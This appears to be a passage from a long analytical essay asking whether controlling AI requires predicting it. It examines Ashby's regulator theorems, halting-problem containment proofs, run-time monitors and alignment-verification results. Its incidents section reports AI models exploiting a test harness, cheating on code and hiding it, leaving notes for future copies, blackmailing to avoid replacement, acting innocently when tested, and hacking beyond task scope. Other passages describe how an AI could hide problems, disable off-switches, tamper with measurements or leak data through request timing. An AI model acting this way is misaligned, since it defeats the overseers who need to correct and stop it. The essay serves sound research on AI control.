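The best argument that control requires prediction starts from the fact that feedback can't act until there is an error to correct. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, illustrate this with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin also sense cold air and trigger heating before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby call the first method error-controlled and the second cause-controlled, and consider the first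 inferior because it always lets some variation through.

Ashby describes this as a paradox in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. A regulator that worked only from errors and succeeded completely would keep the error at zero, so it would lose the only information it could use to succeed.

How much this matters depends on how much harm the first error does. The cow can safely lose a fraction of a degree, but even one mistaken nuclear launch is unacceptable. To prevent such a failure, people have to act on its causes, so they need to know what those causes are and notice them in time. Control does require prediction in these cases, but the forecast can still be short, as when the cow responds to cold air on its skin without knowing tomorrow's weather.

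Delay is another reason to forecast. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) studied chaotic systems that run at least as fast as the controller. They calculated each correction one or more cycles before it was due, which left time to measure, calculate and act. In the logistic map, a correction that arrives two steps after the measurement requires a two-step forecast. Near 0.744, that multiplies any measurement error by about 3.6, which does little damage if the measurement is good. With a delay of 20 steps, the factor is about 376,000, and a measurement error of one in a million ruins the correction. A slow controller of a chaotic system therefore can't get the forecast it needs, and the remedy is a faster controller.

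### What the good regulator theorem proves

Writers often take Conant and Ashby's theorem as proof that control requires a model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) states the theorem as the claim that every good regulator "must contain a model" of the system it regulates, and Yampolskiy quotes a similar version. A pessimist could then argue that people cannot regulate a mind far more capable than their own because they cannot model it.

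Conant and Ashby proved something much narrower. In their setup, a regulator responds to a system's state, and the state and response together determine an outcome. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of variation that is zero when the outcome is always the same. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

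Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, works through an example with three equally likely states, three responses and three outcomes, labelled a, b and c here:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | a | b | c |
| Response 2 | c | a | b |
| Response 3 | b | a | a |

Suppose a regulator tosses a coin to choose between responses 1 and 2 in state 1, and always gives response 2 in state 2 and response 3 in state 3. The outcome is a five times in six and c one time in six, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always gives response 1 in state 1, the outcome is always a and the entropy falls to zero. The proof shows that, in general, a regulator that chooses at random between responses with different outcomes can reduce the entropy by always giving the response whose outcome is already more common. If the responses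 lead to the same outcome, as responses 2 and 3 do in state 2, choosing at random doesn't change the entropy, but Conant and Ashby count it as unnecessary complexity.

So "model" means only that the state determines the response. Harwood notes that a regulator could meet this condition by giving the same response in every state, and it would be odd to call that a model. Conant and Ashby themselves allowed that some optimal regulators, the unnecessarily complex ones, are not models even in their sense. A regulator can also achieve low entropy while producing the wrong outcome. Harwood repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit, which would count as a good regulator by that measure.

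Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he has seen on a work of mathematics, and notes that the proof assumes a regulator with perfect information about the system's state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) likewise finds that the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings. More important for the argument about AI, the regulator in the proof responds to the system's current state, and nothing in the proof requires it to work out a later one. The theorem therefore does not make forecasting a condition of control, even on a generous reading of "model".

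Wentworth also proved a stronger result about a regulator that receives some information early, must store as little as possible, and later learns which of many tasks it faces. The regulator must make optimal decisions, and the tasks must be varied enough that any difference in what it should believe about the system would change the best decision in at least one of them. Under these conditions, it has to keep a genuine model of the system, equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's possible states. This is closer to what the pessimist needs, because people who oversee a general-purpose AI do face many different tasks. But the result is about optimal control, and people may only need control that is good enough.

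Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, replaced Conant and Ashby's theorem with one that covers every regulator able to keep a system within acceptable states. They proved that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. But these beliefs can be trivial. In their example, an observer could interpret a doorstop as permanently believing that the door is in an acceptable position. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model.

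### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Another of Ashby's results, the law of requisite variety, limits what a regulator can do even when it has excellent information. Imagine a dial with six positions, numbered 0 to 5. Something knocks it forward from 0 by anywhere from 0 to 5 places, and an operator who sees where it has stopped tries to return it to 0. An operator who can turn it back by any number of places always succeeds. One who can turn it back only by 0 or 3 places will leave it at 0, 1 or 2. In general, if different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, then

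number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

For the restricted operator this gives 6/2 = 3. The formula holds because anyone who knows the response and the outcome can work out the disturbance, so there can't be more disturbances than pairs of response and outcome.

Neither operator forecasts anything. A perfect forecast of each knock wouldn't help the restricted operator either, who would still have only two responses.

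This law, which Yampolskiy also cites, applies differently to correcting an AI and to stopping it. Correcting an AI while it keeps working may require a different response to each fault, and a very capable AI could cause more kinds of trouble than people have responses for, which seems to support the pessimist. An off switch doesn't fit the law's assumption, because it leads to the same outcome whatever the fault was. A single working switch can therefore be enough however many ways a system can go wrong, as long as it is acceptable for the system to be off, which it wouldn't be for an aircraft's flight controls in mid-air.

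A looser goal also reduces the variety that people need. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) considers the logistic map at r = 5, where the values tend to leave the range between 0 and 1. Disturbances change r by up to 0.6 at each step, and the controller can change it by at most 0.5. The controller can still keep the values within the range indefinitely if the starting value is suitable, because it doesn't have to hold them at any particular point.

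### The timing condition

Chin and colleagues count too little reaction time as one way to lack variety. The time that people need can be divided into three parts. Suppose a system starts to go wrong at time zero and the harm becomes irreversible at time H. People take some time to detect the problem, more time to decide what to do, and more again before their action takes effect. Without a forecast, they can prevent irreversible harm only if

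detection + decision + action < H

An early warning removes the detection time. If it comes W before the system starts to go wrong, the condition becomes

decision + action < H + W

If decision and action together take less than H, people don't need a forecast as long as they detect the problem quickly enough. If they take longer than H, people need a warning before anything goes wrong, early enough to make up the difference. In Wiener's example, the machine finishes before anyone knows to turn it off, so detection comes too late.

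For a slow case, suppose an AI system orders stock for a chain of pharmacies and begins to order far too much. The supplier accepts cancellations for 14 days. The manager reads a report every 7 days, takes 2 days to decide and needs 1 day to cancel. The manager can therefore cancel an excess order within 10 days, without a forecast and with 4 days to spare. If the report came every 30 days, the total could reach 33 days and control could fail, even with the same AI.

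For a fast case, suppose a trading program starts losing 10 million dollars a minute, and the firm will collapse if it loses 100 million. H is then 10 minutes. The staff need 15 minutes in total: 4 to notice, 8 to decide and 3 to disconnect the program. Even if they noticed instantly, they would need 11 minutes, so they need a warning more than a minute before the losses begin. The firm could instead install an automatic limit that halts trading once losses reach 20 million dollars. It would act after 2 minutes without forecasting anything, because the staff would have made the decision in advance.

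Average times can mislead. If the pharmacy manager is usually prompt but leaves one report in 50 unread for two weeks, the condition can fail 2 percent of the time. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm.

The timing condition is necessary but not sufficient. People who act in time still need an action that works.

### An experiment on prediction

Kandul and colleagues compared how well people predict an AI with how well they predict another person. They used a video game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags on the Moon. In June 2022, 119 students in Zurich each played 30 practice rounds. Most never landed, and the average success rate was 10.5 percent. The students then watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human operator. Each recording stopped after 50 to 75 percent of the flight, and the students guessed whether the landing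 would succeed. They could earn money for correct guesses but got no feedback between recordings. Only some of them knew whether the AI or the human was flying.

| Correct guesses (%) | AI flying | Human flying |
|---|---|---|
| Students who knew who was flying: successful landings | 61.6 | 69.8 |
| Students who knew who was flying: failed landings | 54.2 | 65.9 |
| Students who did not know: successful landings | 58.6 | 65.6 |
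| Students who did not know: failed landings | 57.5 | 66.2 |

Guesses about the human were correct about 9 percentage points more often than guesses about the AI. Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to the AI's unusual technique. The AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground between them, while people tended to steady the craft above the pad before landing. The students didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. Those who were better at landing the craft were more confident in their guesses but no more accurate.

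Sixty percent of the recorded landings succeeded, so always guessing "success" would have scored 60 percent. The students' overall score for the AI was slightly lower, at 58 to 59 percent. They didn't know the success rate, but their guesses would have added little to a record of past performance.

The experiment measured only prediction, since no student could stop a landing or take over the controls. Kandul and colleagues conclude that their results raise doubts about people's ability to control AI, at least in some contexts. Whether they do depends on how people can intervene. Suppose the students who knew who was flying had taken over from the AI whenever they expected a crash, and had then landed successfully 10.5 percent of the time, as in practice. The success rate would have fallen from 60 percent to about 42. Even perfect foresight would have raised it only from 60 percent to about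 64, because the students were poor pilots. If they had instead had a button that safely aborted the landing, the same imperfect guesses would have prevented 54 percent of the crashes but also stopped 38 percent of the good landings. That could be a useful degree of control if crashes did great harm and aborted landings did little.

### When the system works against the correction

In all the cases so far, nothing is trying to defeat the controller. Conant and Ashby call the regulated system the regulator's "opponent", but their proof assumes that the probabilities of its states are fixed or change only slowly. An AI that didn't want people to correct it could choose its behaviour in response to theirs. It could lengthen the detection time by hiding a problem, or it could disable the switch. It could also wait for an opportunity to do irreversible harm quickly, which would shorten H. Response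 times from tests in which the system cooperated would then be weak evidence of whether people could stop it.

People may still not need to forecast an opponent's moves if they can limit its power. Suppose someone is holding the logistic map near 0.744 and an opponent can secretly change r by up to 0.005 at each step. After each correction, the opponent can push the value at most about 0.19 × 0.005, or 0.00095, away from the target. Cancelling that takes a change in r of about 0.0095. A controller who can change r by 0.01 can therefore keep the value within about 0.001 of the target indefinitely, whatever the opponent does. Similarly, Ott and colleagues note that random noise doesn't upset their method if it stays within a small enough bound.

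The controller in this example has to be nearly twice as strong as the opponent and measure x accurately. It also relies on the opponent's limit of 0.005, which is itself a prediction about what the opponent can do rather than what it will choose. People might try to enforce such a limit on an AI by withholding network access or permissions, but the limit fails if the AI has abilities nobody anticipated. If the AI can tamper with the measurements, the controller may go on correcting a deviation that doesn't exist while the real one grows.

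## Arguments from unpredictability to loss of control

If nobody can anticipate an AI's abilities, people may set its limits in the wrong place. Several writers have tried to prove that this problem is permanent. The shortest proof is one that Yampolskiy published in 2019 about superintelligence, by which he means a system smarter than any person:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
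2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence. (This step fails as it stands.)
4. By definition nobody is that smart, so nobody can accurately predict the decisions.

Given a few million years, a clerk with the program's code could work out each decision by following the instructions with pencil and paper, without becoming any smarter. Some decisions are also easy to predict, such as a superintelligent chess player's move when only one is legal. The proof is much more plausible if "predict" means predicting all the decisions, unaided, as fast as the system makes them. That version supports the claim in Yampolskiy's abstract that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals.

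This is a claim about action-level prediction. Yampolskiy connects it with Vernor Vinge's principle that a lower intelligence can't accurately predict all the decisions of a higher one. According to one formulation he quotes, the principle implies that an agent designing another agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. Engineers already do this, as AlphaZero's developers did.

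In blog posts from 2008, Yudkowsky distinguished this kind of unpredictability from noise. Nobody can forecast the moves of a strong chess engine or of a program that plays at random, but only the engine will predictably beat a good club player. Yampolskiy accepts this, and writes that we can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing its intermediate steps. He also quotes Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's suggestion that inspecting a smarter agent's design may let people predict the consequences of running it.

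This concession helps the optimist less than it may seem to, because people can predict an outcome without being able to prevent it. Someone who plays against the engine can predict with near certainty that they will lose. Yampolskiy also quotes Bostrom's forecast that a superintelligence would start a wave of space colonization travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Even if that forecast is right, it gives nobody a way to stop the wave.

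Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible. The argument needs a premise that he doesn't state:

1. Nobody can predict all the specific actions of a superintelligence.
2. (Missing) An AI is 100% safe only if people can predict all its specific actions.
3. So a 100% safe superintelligence is impossible.

The missing premise is false. If every action a system can take is acceptable, the system is safe whichever one it takes. The premise also rests on a confusion between being safe and being known to be safe, since a system might never do harm even if nobody could have proved this beforehand.

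Yampolskiy's own survey of earlier work contains a better premise. An AI is "strongly cognitively uncontainable" if it can win by using options that people didn't imagine, couldn't invent and wouldn't understand even if they glimpsed them in advance. People who face such an AI can't list the acceptable actions and be confident that it has no others. How plausible this is depends on the domain. The survey quotes the argument that the 10th century could not have contained the 20th, and that human psychology is complicated and full of surprises. By contrast, people know chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The premise is therefore much stronger for an AI that talks to millions of people than for one that only adjusts the temperature of a furnace. Yampolskiy adds that we can still strive for "Safer AI", because we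 can make some predictions about the systems we design.

### The halting problem and containment

Yampolskiy's proof compares the intelligence of a person and a machine, so it leaves open whether another machine could make the prediction. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued that every possible checker is limited. They started from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input.

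Turing proved that the question of whether a program eventually stops is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program and input. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "it stops" and stopping if the answer is "it runs forever". The algorithm would therefore be wrong about that program.

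Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if that run ever finishes, carries out an operation called HarmHumans. Running T harms nobody, because it is an isolated computation.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. Suppose that a checker, Harm(R, D), correctly answers whether running R on D will harm people, for every program R and input D.
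5. Give it HaltHarm as the program and the pair (T, I) as the input. Its answer is "yes" exactly when T stops on I.
6. The checker would then solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so there is no such checker.

For instance, suppose T searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. To predict whether HaltHarm will harm anyone, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which states that no such number exists.

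The same reasoning extends well beyond harm. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that every non-trivial question about what a program computes is undecidable. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. This result, known as Rice's theorem, doesn't cover questions about the program's text, such as whether it has fewer than a thousand lines.

The reduction is correct, but it's a theorem about forecasting. Getting from there to a loss of control takes several more steps:

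1. No algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether a run will harm people.
2. A superintelligence can simulate any program, and its input may be as complex as the state of the world.
3. Containing it means preventing it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm, and allowing it to act otherwise.
4. So no algorithm can contain a superintelligence.
5. (Missing) People can control a superintelligence only with an algorithm that contains it in this sense.
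6. So people can't control a superintelligence.

The paper defines containment as a forecast made before the run. Its control program calls Harm(R, D), then disables the run if the answer is yes and allows it if the answer is no. This definition already assumes that control consists of forecasting, so the theorem gives no independent reason to think that control needs a forecast.

The definition also requires the controller to allow every harmless run. A controller that refused all programs, or any that looked doubtful, would not count as containing them, even if nobody was harmed. Such a controller might be commercially useless, but it would still be in control.

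### Arbitrary programs and designed ones

When the paper came out in a journal, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics but objects to the conclusion. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers want to know about the particular program they have designed. For example, anyone can predict what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has many proofs, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

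Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accepted that formal verification, mathematically proving that a program meets a specification, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. But they argued that a superintelligence could not help with problems such as epidemics and climate change if it were restricted in this way. In their view, it would have to be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, so checking it would mean checking every program it might run.

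CSER answered that designers could build the AI so that it doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper is also a universal machine, as Turing pointed out, yet people are partly predictable because they choose what to compute for reasons. Simulating a program is also different from doing what it would do, so someone who works through the code of a computer virus on paper doesn't infect any computers. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues relies on this difference, since it assumes that running T is harmless whatever T is. Their answer works only if the AI acts on the results of arbitrary computations, because its conduct could then depend on whether one of those computations stops.

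The general problem can be undecidable while many individual cases are solvable with enough work. Alfonseca and colleagues used "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, to illustrate the difficulty. They reported that about 40 five-state machines remained unsolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. This supports CSER's point about particular programs, but the proof took many people years of work, and these programs are far simpler than any AI.

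CSER's reply defeats the claim of impossibility, but it doesn't show that anyone can verify today's AI models. Developers train these models rather than writing each instruction in a form that suits a proof. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

### Stopping harm at run time

Monitoring HaltHarm is simpler than analysing it. A monitor that blocks HarmHumans whenever the program is about to carry it out would prevent harm without anyone having to know beforehand whether T stops. If T stops, the monitor blocks HarmHumans, and if T runs forever, the program never reaches it.

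Computer-security researchers had worked out the theory of such monitors before the argument about superintelligence appeared. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) considered monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program if it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Any violation of such a rule occurs within a finite number of steps, and nothing later can undo it.

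One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor terminates the program when it first tries to send a message. By contrast, no monitor of this kind can enforce the rule that a seller eventually delivers what a customer has paid for, because at every moment the seller might still deliver later.

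*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with checks that accept or reject a program before it runs. Take the rule that a program must never write to the first 512 cells of a disk, which hold the data a computer needs to start up. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever break this rule, since that is as hard as the halting problem. A monitor can still enforce the rule by stopping the program when it is about to write to one of those cells. The monitor only needs to predict the program's next step, and a similarly short forecast was enough to stabilize the logistic map.

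*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the journal version of the containment paper as showing that nobody can decide "at runtime" whether an action will cause harm. The 2016 proof doesn't support that description, because it concerns forecasting everything a program will ever do, and a monitor that recognises HarmHumans as the next operation doesn't need such a forecast.

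Such a monitor works only if it can stop the program and the program can't tamper with it, both of which Schneider lists as assumptions. He gives the example of a rule that limits how many seconds anyone may have to wait for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule because it can halt a program but not the clock. An AI that runs a power grid raises a similar problem, because harm may continue after the program stops.

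The monitor must also recognise the harmful operation. This is easy in the proof, where harm is labelled HarmHumans, but real programs have no such label. Schneider points out that even the rule about messages requires someone to identify every way the program could send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. For example, an AI might leak a file by encoding it in the timing of harmless-looking requests. If the designers didn't count this as sending, the file would get out even if the monitor enforced their rule perfectly.

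The difficulty has now moved from predictability to specifiability. It moves the same way in Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), where *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* considers an AI that always finishes its computation, together with a judge function that approves or rejects each output. Checking every possible input in advance is possible in principle. But an input of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, has around 10³⁰ possible values, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them a second would need about 40,000 years. It takes less computation to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any rejected output with an approved dummy. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, but Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge function.

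Recognising some harms also requires predicting events outside the AI. A monitor can see that an AI is about to send a farmer advice on pesticides, but whether the advice will lead to a poisoned river depends on the farmer, the weather and the soil. To judge this, the monitor doesn't need to predict the AI, but it does need to predict the effects of the AI's action. The halting problem has no bearing on how hard that is.

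People can reduce both burdens by forbidding more than they need to. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a check that accepts only programs that finish within 100 steps. It never accepts a program that runs forever, but it rejects many that would finish later. Similarly, an organisation could forbid an AI from sending any message to anyone outside it, instead of trying to define a harmful message. This would make the AI less useful, and some systems would lose so much usefulness that there would be no reason to have them.

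### Computational irreducibility

A different argument allows that someone could forecast an AI, but only by doing as much computation as the AI does. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its future state. To find out where it will be after a million steps, one has to compute the million steps. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will show irreducible and unpredictable behaviour. The pessimistic argument would then go as follows:

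1. Advanced AI is computationally irreducible.
2. So nobody can find out everything it will do faster than by running it.
3. (Missing) People can control a system only if they can find out everything it will do faster than by running it.
4. So people can't control advanced AI.

A run-time monitor is a counterexample to the missing premise. Even for forecasting, irreducibility is less of an obstacle than it seems, because it applies to the complete state of a system and people usually want to know much less than that.

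Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested how much detail a prediction could leave out. They used cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Those three values can combine in eight ways, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Some rules produce patterns that look random.

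Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a simplified value, and looked for a new rule that would correctly update the blocks without using the discarded detail. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces complicated, seemingly random patterns. But if a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow a simple rule: a block stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Any stretch of blocks that are 1 therefore shrinks steadily from both ends. If a row has a single stretch of 100 such blocks and all its other blocks are 0, we can predict that the stretch will be gone after 150 steps of the original rule, without computing the random-looking detail.

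Their most relevant case is rule 110, which is a universal computer and the only one of the 256 rules that they considered proven to be irreducible. They noticed that the sequence 01010 can appear only in the starting row, so an observer can predict that it will be absent at every later step. They call this prediction trivial, and it is trivial as physics, but it could be just what someone concerned with safety needs. If 01010 were the command to open a dam, a proof that an irreducible machine will never generate it would be very valuable.

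The dam's owners would do better to design the system so that it cannot issue the dangerous command than to rely on luck to rule that command out. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton in which each cell holds both a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow the simple shrinking rule, so the automaton as a whole is irreducible but its digits are easy to forecast. An engineer could similarly separate the part of a system that operates the dam from the part that does the complicated computation, provided the second part cannot influence the first.

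These results don't show that every irreducible system has a useful coarse description. Israeli and Goldenfeld found none for sixteen of the rules, and they didn't know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. No one has found a set of "blocks" for a large AI model that would reliably separate harmful from harmless behaviour. Irreducibility alone doesn't rule out such a set, but people who rely on a coarse forecast have to show that they have one.

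### Developers who were surprised

The theorems are about all possible programs. Evidence about actual AI models could support a more modest conclusion, that developers have little control over the models they are building now. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem, collects such evidence in MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. Readers may take its examples to support this argument:

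1. AI models have behaved in ways that their developers neither intended nor expected.
2. (Missing) Developers can stop or correct only behaviour that they expected.
3. So developers have very limited ability to control AI models.

The missing premise is false of most technology. Carmakers recall cars for faults they didn't foresee. So whether the examples support the conclusion depends on what happened after the surprise.

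In 2025 xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. After the remarks were public, xAI ordered Grok not to look up what Elon Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. The company therefore still had some ability to correct the system. MIRI argues that such patches leave the cause in place, because developers don't understand the underlying model well enough to find it. If MIRI is right, developers can correct each failure once they see it but should expect others. Whether this is tolerable depends on how much harm each failure does before anyone notices it.

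MIRI also cites an estimate that about 76,000 conversations a day with AI models have severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality. This is a poor example of unpredictability, because anyone who accepts the estimate can forecast tens of thousands more such conversations tomorrow. The difficulty for developers is detecting these conversations and deciding where encouragement ends and feeding a delusion begins, which is a problem of specification.

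An incident with OpenAI's o1 model is better evidence for a loss of control. In an OpenAI test, o1 had to break into a computer and retrieve a secret file, but a bug kept the computer from starting. The model scanned its surroundings, found a second flaw that gave it access to the program hosting the test, and used that access to start the computer with instructions to copy the file to o1. Only the route was a surprise, since retrieving the file was the assigned outcome, but that route went outside the limits the testers thought they had set. The incident makes it more plausible that people will fail to list all the options open to a capable system, which is a premise the pessimist needs. It happened in a test and did no lasting harm.

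Other examples involve resistance to correction. A user reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, apologised when caught, and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. An early version of Claude Opus 4 tried to write self-propagating programs and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, to undermine its developers' intentions. In artificial scenarios, models from several companies blackmailed officials when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Researchers have also found models that can recognise a test and behave innocently to pass it. These behaviours threaten control directly and would do so even if developers had forecast every instance, so their unpredictability adds little to the argument for loss of control.

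A more recent incident took place outside a simulation. Großmann quotes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope of their task and continued anyway. One explained that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were doing the same. The instructions were clear enough for the agents to know that they were exceeding them, but their disposition to stay within limits failed, and so did the barriers that should have held them when it did.

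MIRI's page opens with a stronger argument than its list of surprises. It quotes a 2023 statement by OpenAI's Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever that current alignment techniques depend on humans' ability to supervise AI, and that humans won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. This argument depends on whether people can evaluate what an AI has done, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, rather than on whether they can forecast what it will do.

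### Proofs that nobody can verify alignment

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply the mathematics of undecidability to alignment instead of harm. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that nobody can formally certify an AI's alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. Whether a program in a general-purpose language has a given alignment property is undecidable, by Rice's theorem. For a simple feedforward neural network, where information passes through a fixed series of layers, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the networks grow. Großmann, who is not optimistic about alignment, points out that these are worst-case results and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

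In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that, for a broad class of self-modification rules, no algorithm can tell for every starting program whether the next modification will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of preserving safety under a change. He accepts that an exhaustive search can in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although the search may take too long to be practical.

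From this he infers that a system can be permanently certified only if it has stopped changing what it does. Here he again confuses arbitrary programs with particular ones. One rule in the class his theorem covers looks at the answer a program gives to one fixed question. If the answer is even, the next version answers every question with that number plus two. If the answer is odd, the next version answers every question with 1, which stands for a harmful act. A program that starts by answering 0 to everything will go on to answer 2, then 4, then 6. It never stops changing, but it is easy to see that it will never answer 1.

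Gumbau Mezquita also shows that a system can pass every test in a growing series and still fail on the next untested input. At each stage, the system he constructs behaves correctly on the inputs tested so far and incorrectly on all others. People who rely on tests therefore need a further reason to think that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. He doesn't suggest that such a system is likely to arise by accident, and he states that his theorems do not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

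In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study an automated gate that accepts or rejects each update an AI proposes to itself. They prove that no gate can both accept every update that is an improvement and reject every update that isn't. To do so, they construct an update that runs the gate on itself, then behaves well if the gate rejects it and badly if the gate accepts it. The result also holds for randomized gates, even if they are allowed to err a third of the time. It goes further than Rice's theorem because it describes how an update could exploit the gate judging it.

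For control, however, rejecting bad updates matters more than accepting every good one. A gate can keep out all bad updates by rejecting every update, or by accepting only those with a checked proof of improvement, which still allows some progress. The theorem shows that a gate that never accepts a bad update will miss some improvements. This leads to a loss of control only if people are unwilling to miss them, perhaps because a competitor with a less strict gate is pulling ahead.

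Guarantees return if the gate examines a limited number of proposals and scores each by running it for a limited time. But Moser and colleagues also prove, by constructing an example, that every update in a series can raise this limited score while lowering the true one. People supervising such a process could approve every step on good evidence and still end with a worse system than they began with. To avoid this, they would need to check the limited score against the true objective from time to time, or keep an earlier version that they can restore.

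The language of such results can easily overstate what they prove. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), for example, includes a theorem called "Universal Alignment Impossibility". According to this theorem, for any countable list of alignment techniques, there is some policy (a rule that determines what a system does) that none of them aligns. The theorem doesn't show that developers will ever produce such a policy, and one technique on the list could still work for every policy they do produce.

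Limits on alignment can also coexist with guarantees about control. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* summarises two papers by one author for a 2026 conference. The first proves that aligning an AI with all human values is intractable. The second shows that corrigibility is one of the narrower objectives to which this limit doesn't apply, and bounds the probability that corrigibility fails when the system learns or plans imperfectly. These guarantees apply to a real system only if it satisfies the assumptions of the mathematical model. Still, someone who argues that people can't control AI because they can't align it with everything they value must also explain why corrigibility would fail.

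### Premises that would make the step valid

An argument from unpredictability to loss of control needs a premise that rules out the ways of controlling a system without forecasting all its behaviour. Several premises could do this for a particular system:

- **Speed.** The system can do irreversible harm before people or automatic monitors can detect the problem and act, so the timing condition fails without an early warning.
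- **Unrecognisable harm.** People can neither confine the system to acceptable actions nor recognise a harmful action when the system is about to take it.
- **No refusal.** People will run the system, or accept its updates, even when they have no good grounds for thinking that it is safe.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. The premise about speed depends on what the system has access to and how quickly its overseers respond. Unrecognisable harm is more plausible in persuasion or novel biology than in chess. The last premise is about companies and governments, so no theorem about programs can support it.

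A pessimist can also combine unpredictability with opposition, as in a game against a stronger player:

1. The system has an aim that human intervention would frustrate.
2. It is better than people at finding ways to achieve its aims, including ways that they can't foresee.
3. The limits that people have placed on it leave open at least one way to avoid intervention until it has done irreversible harm.
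4. So it will probably find such a way, and people will lose control.

Yampolskiy's result supports the claim that people can't foresee the system's methods, which makes it harder to block them all in advance. But unpredictability gives no reason to think that the system has an aim that intervention would frustrate. A random number generator is harder to predict than any chess engine, and it has no aims. The usual support for that premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have similar reasons to avoid interference.

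Engineers can do more to make the premise about limits false than any of the other premises. They can withhold access, slow the system down, keep critical controls separate and refuse updates they can't check. It is uncertain how well these measures would work against a system much more capable than its designers, and tests on weaker systems provide only indirect evidence.

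## Arguments from incomplete instructions to loss of control

Pessimists also argue that nobody can state human values completely, so anyone who gives a powerful AI a goal will leave something out. They conclude that the AI will then pursue the wrong thing and that people won't be able to control it.

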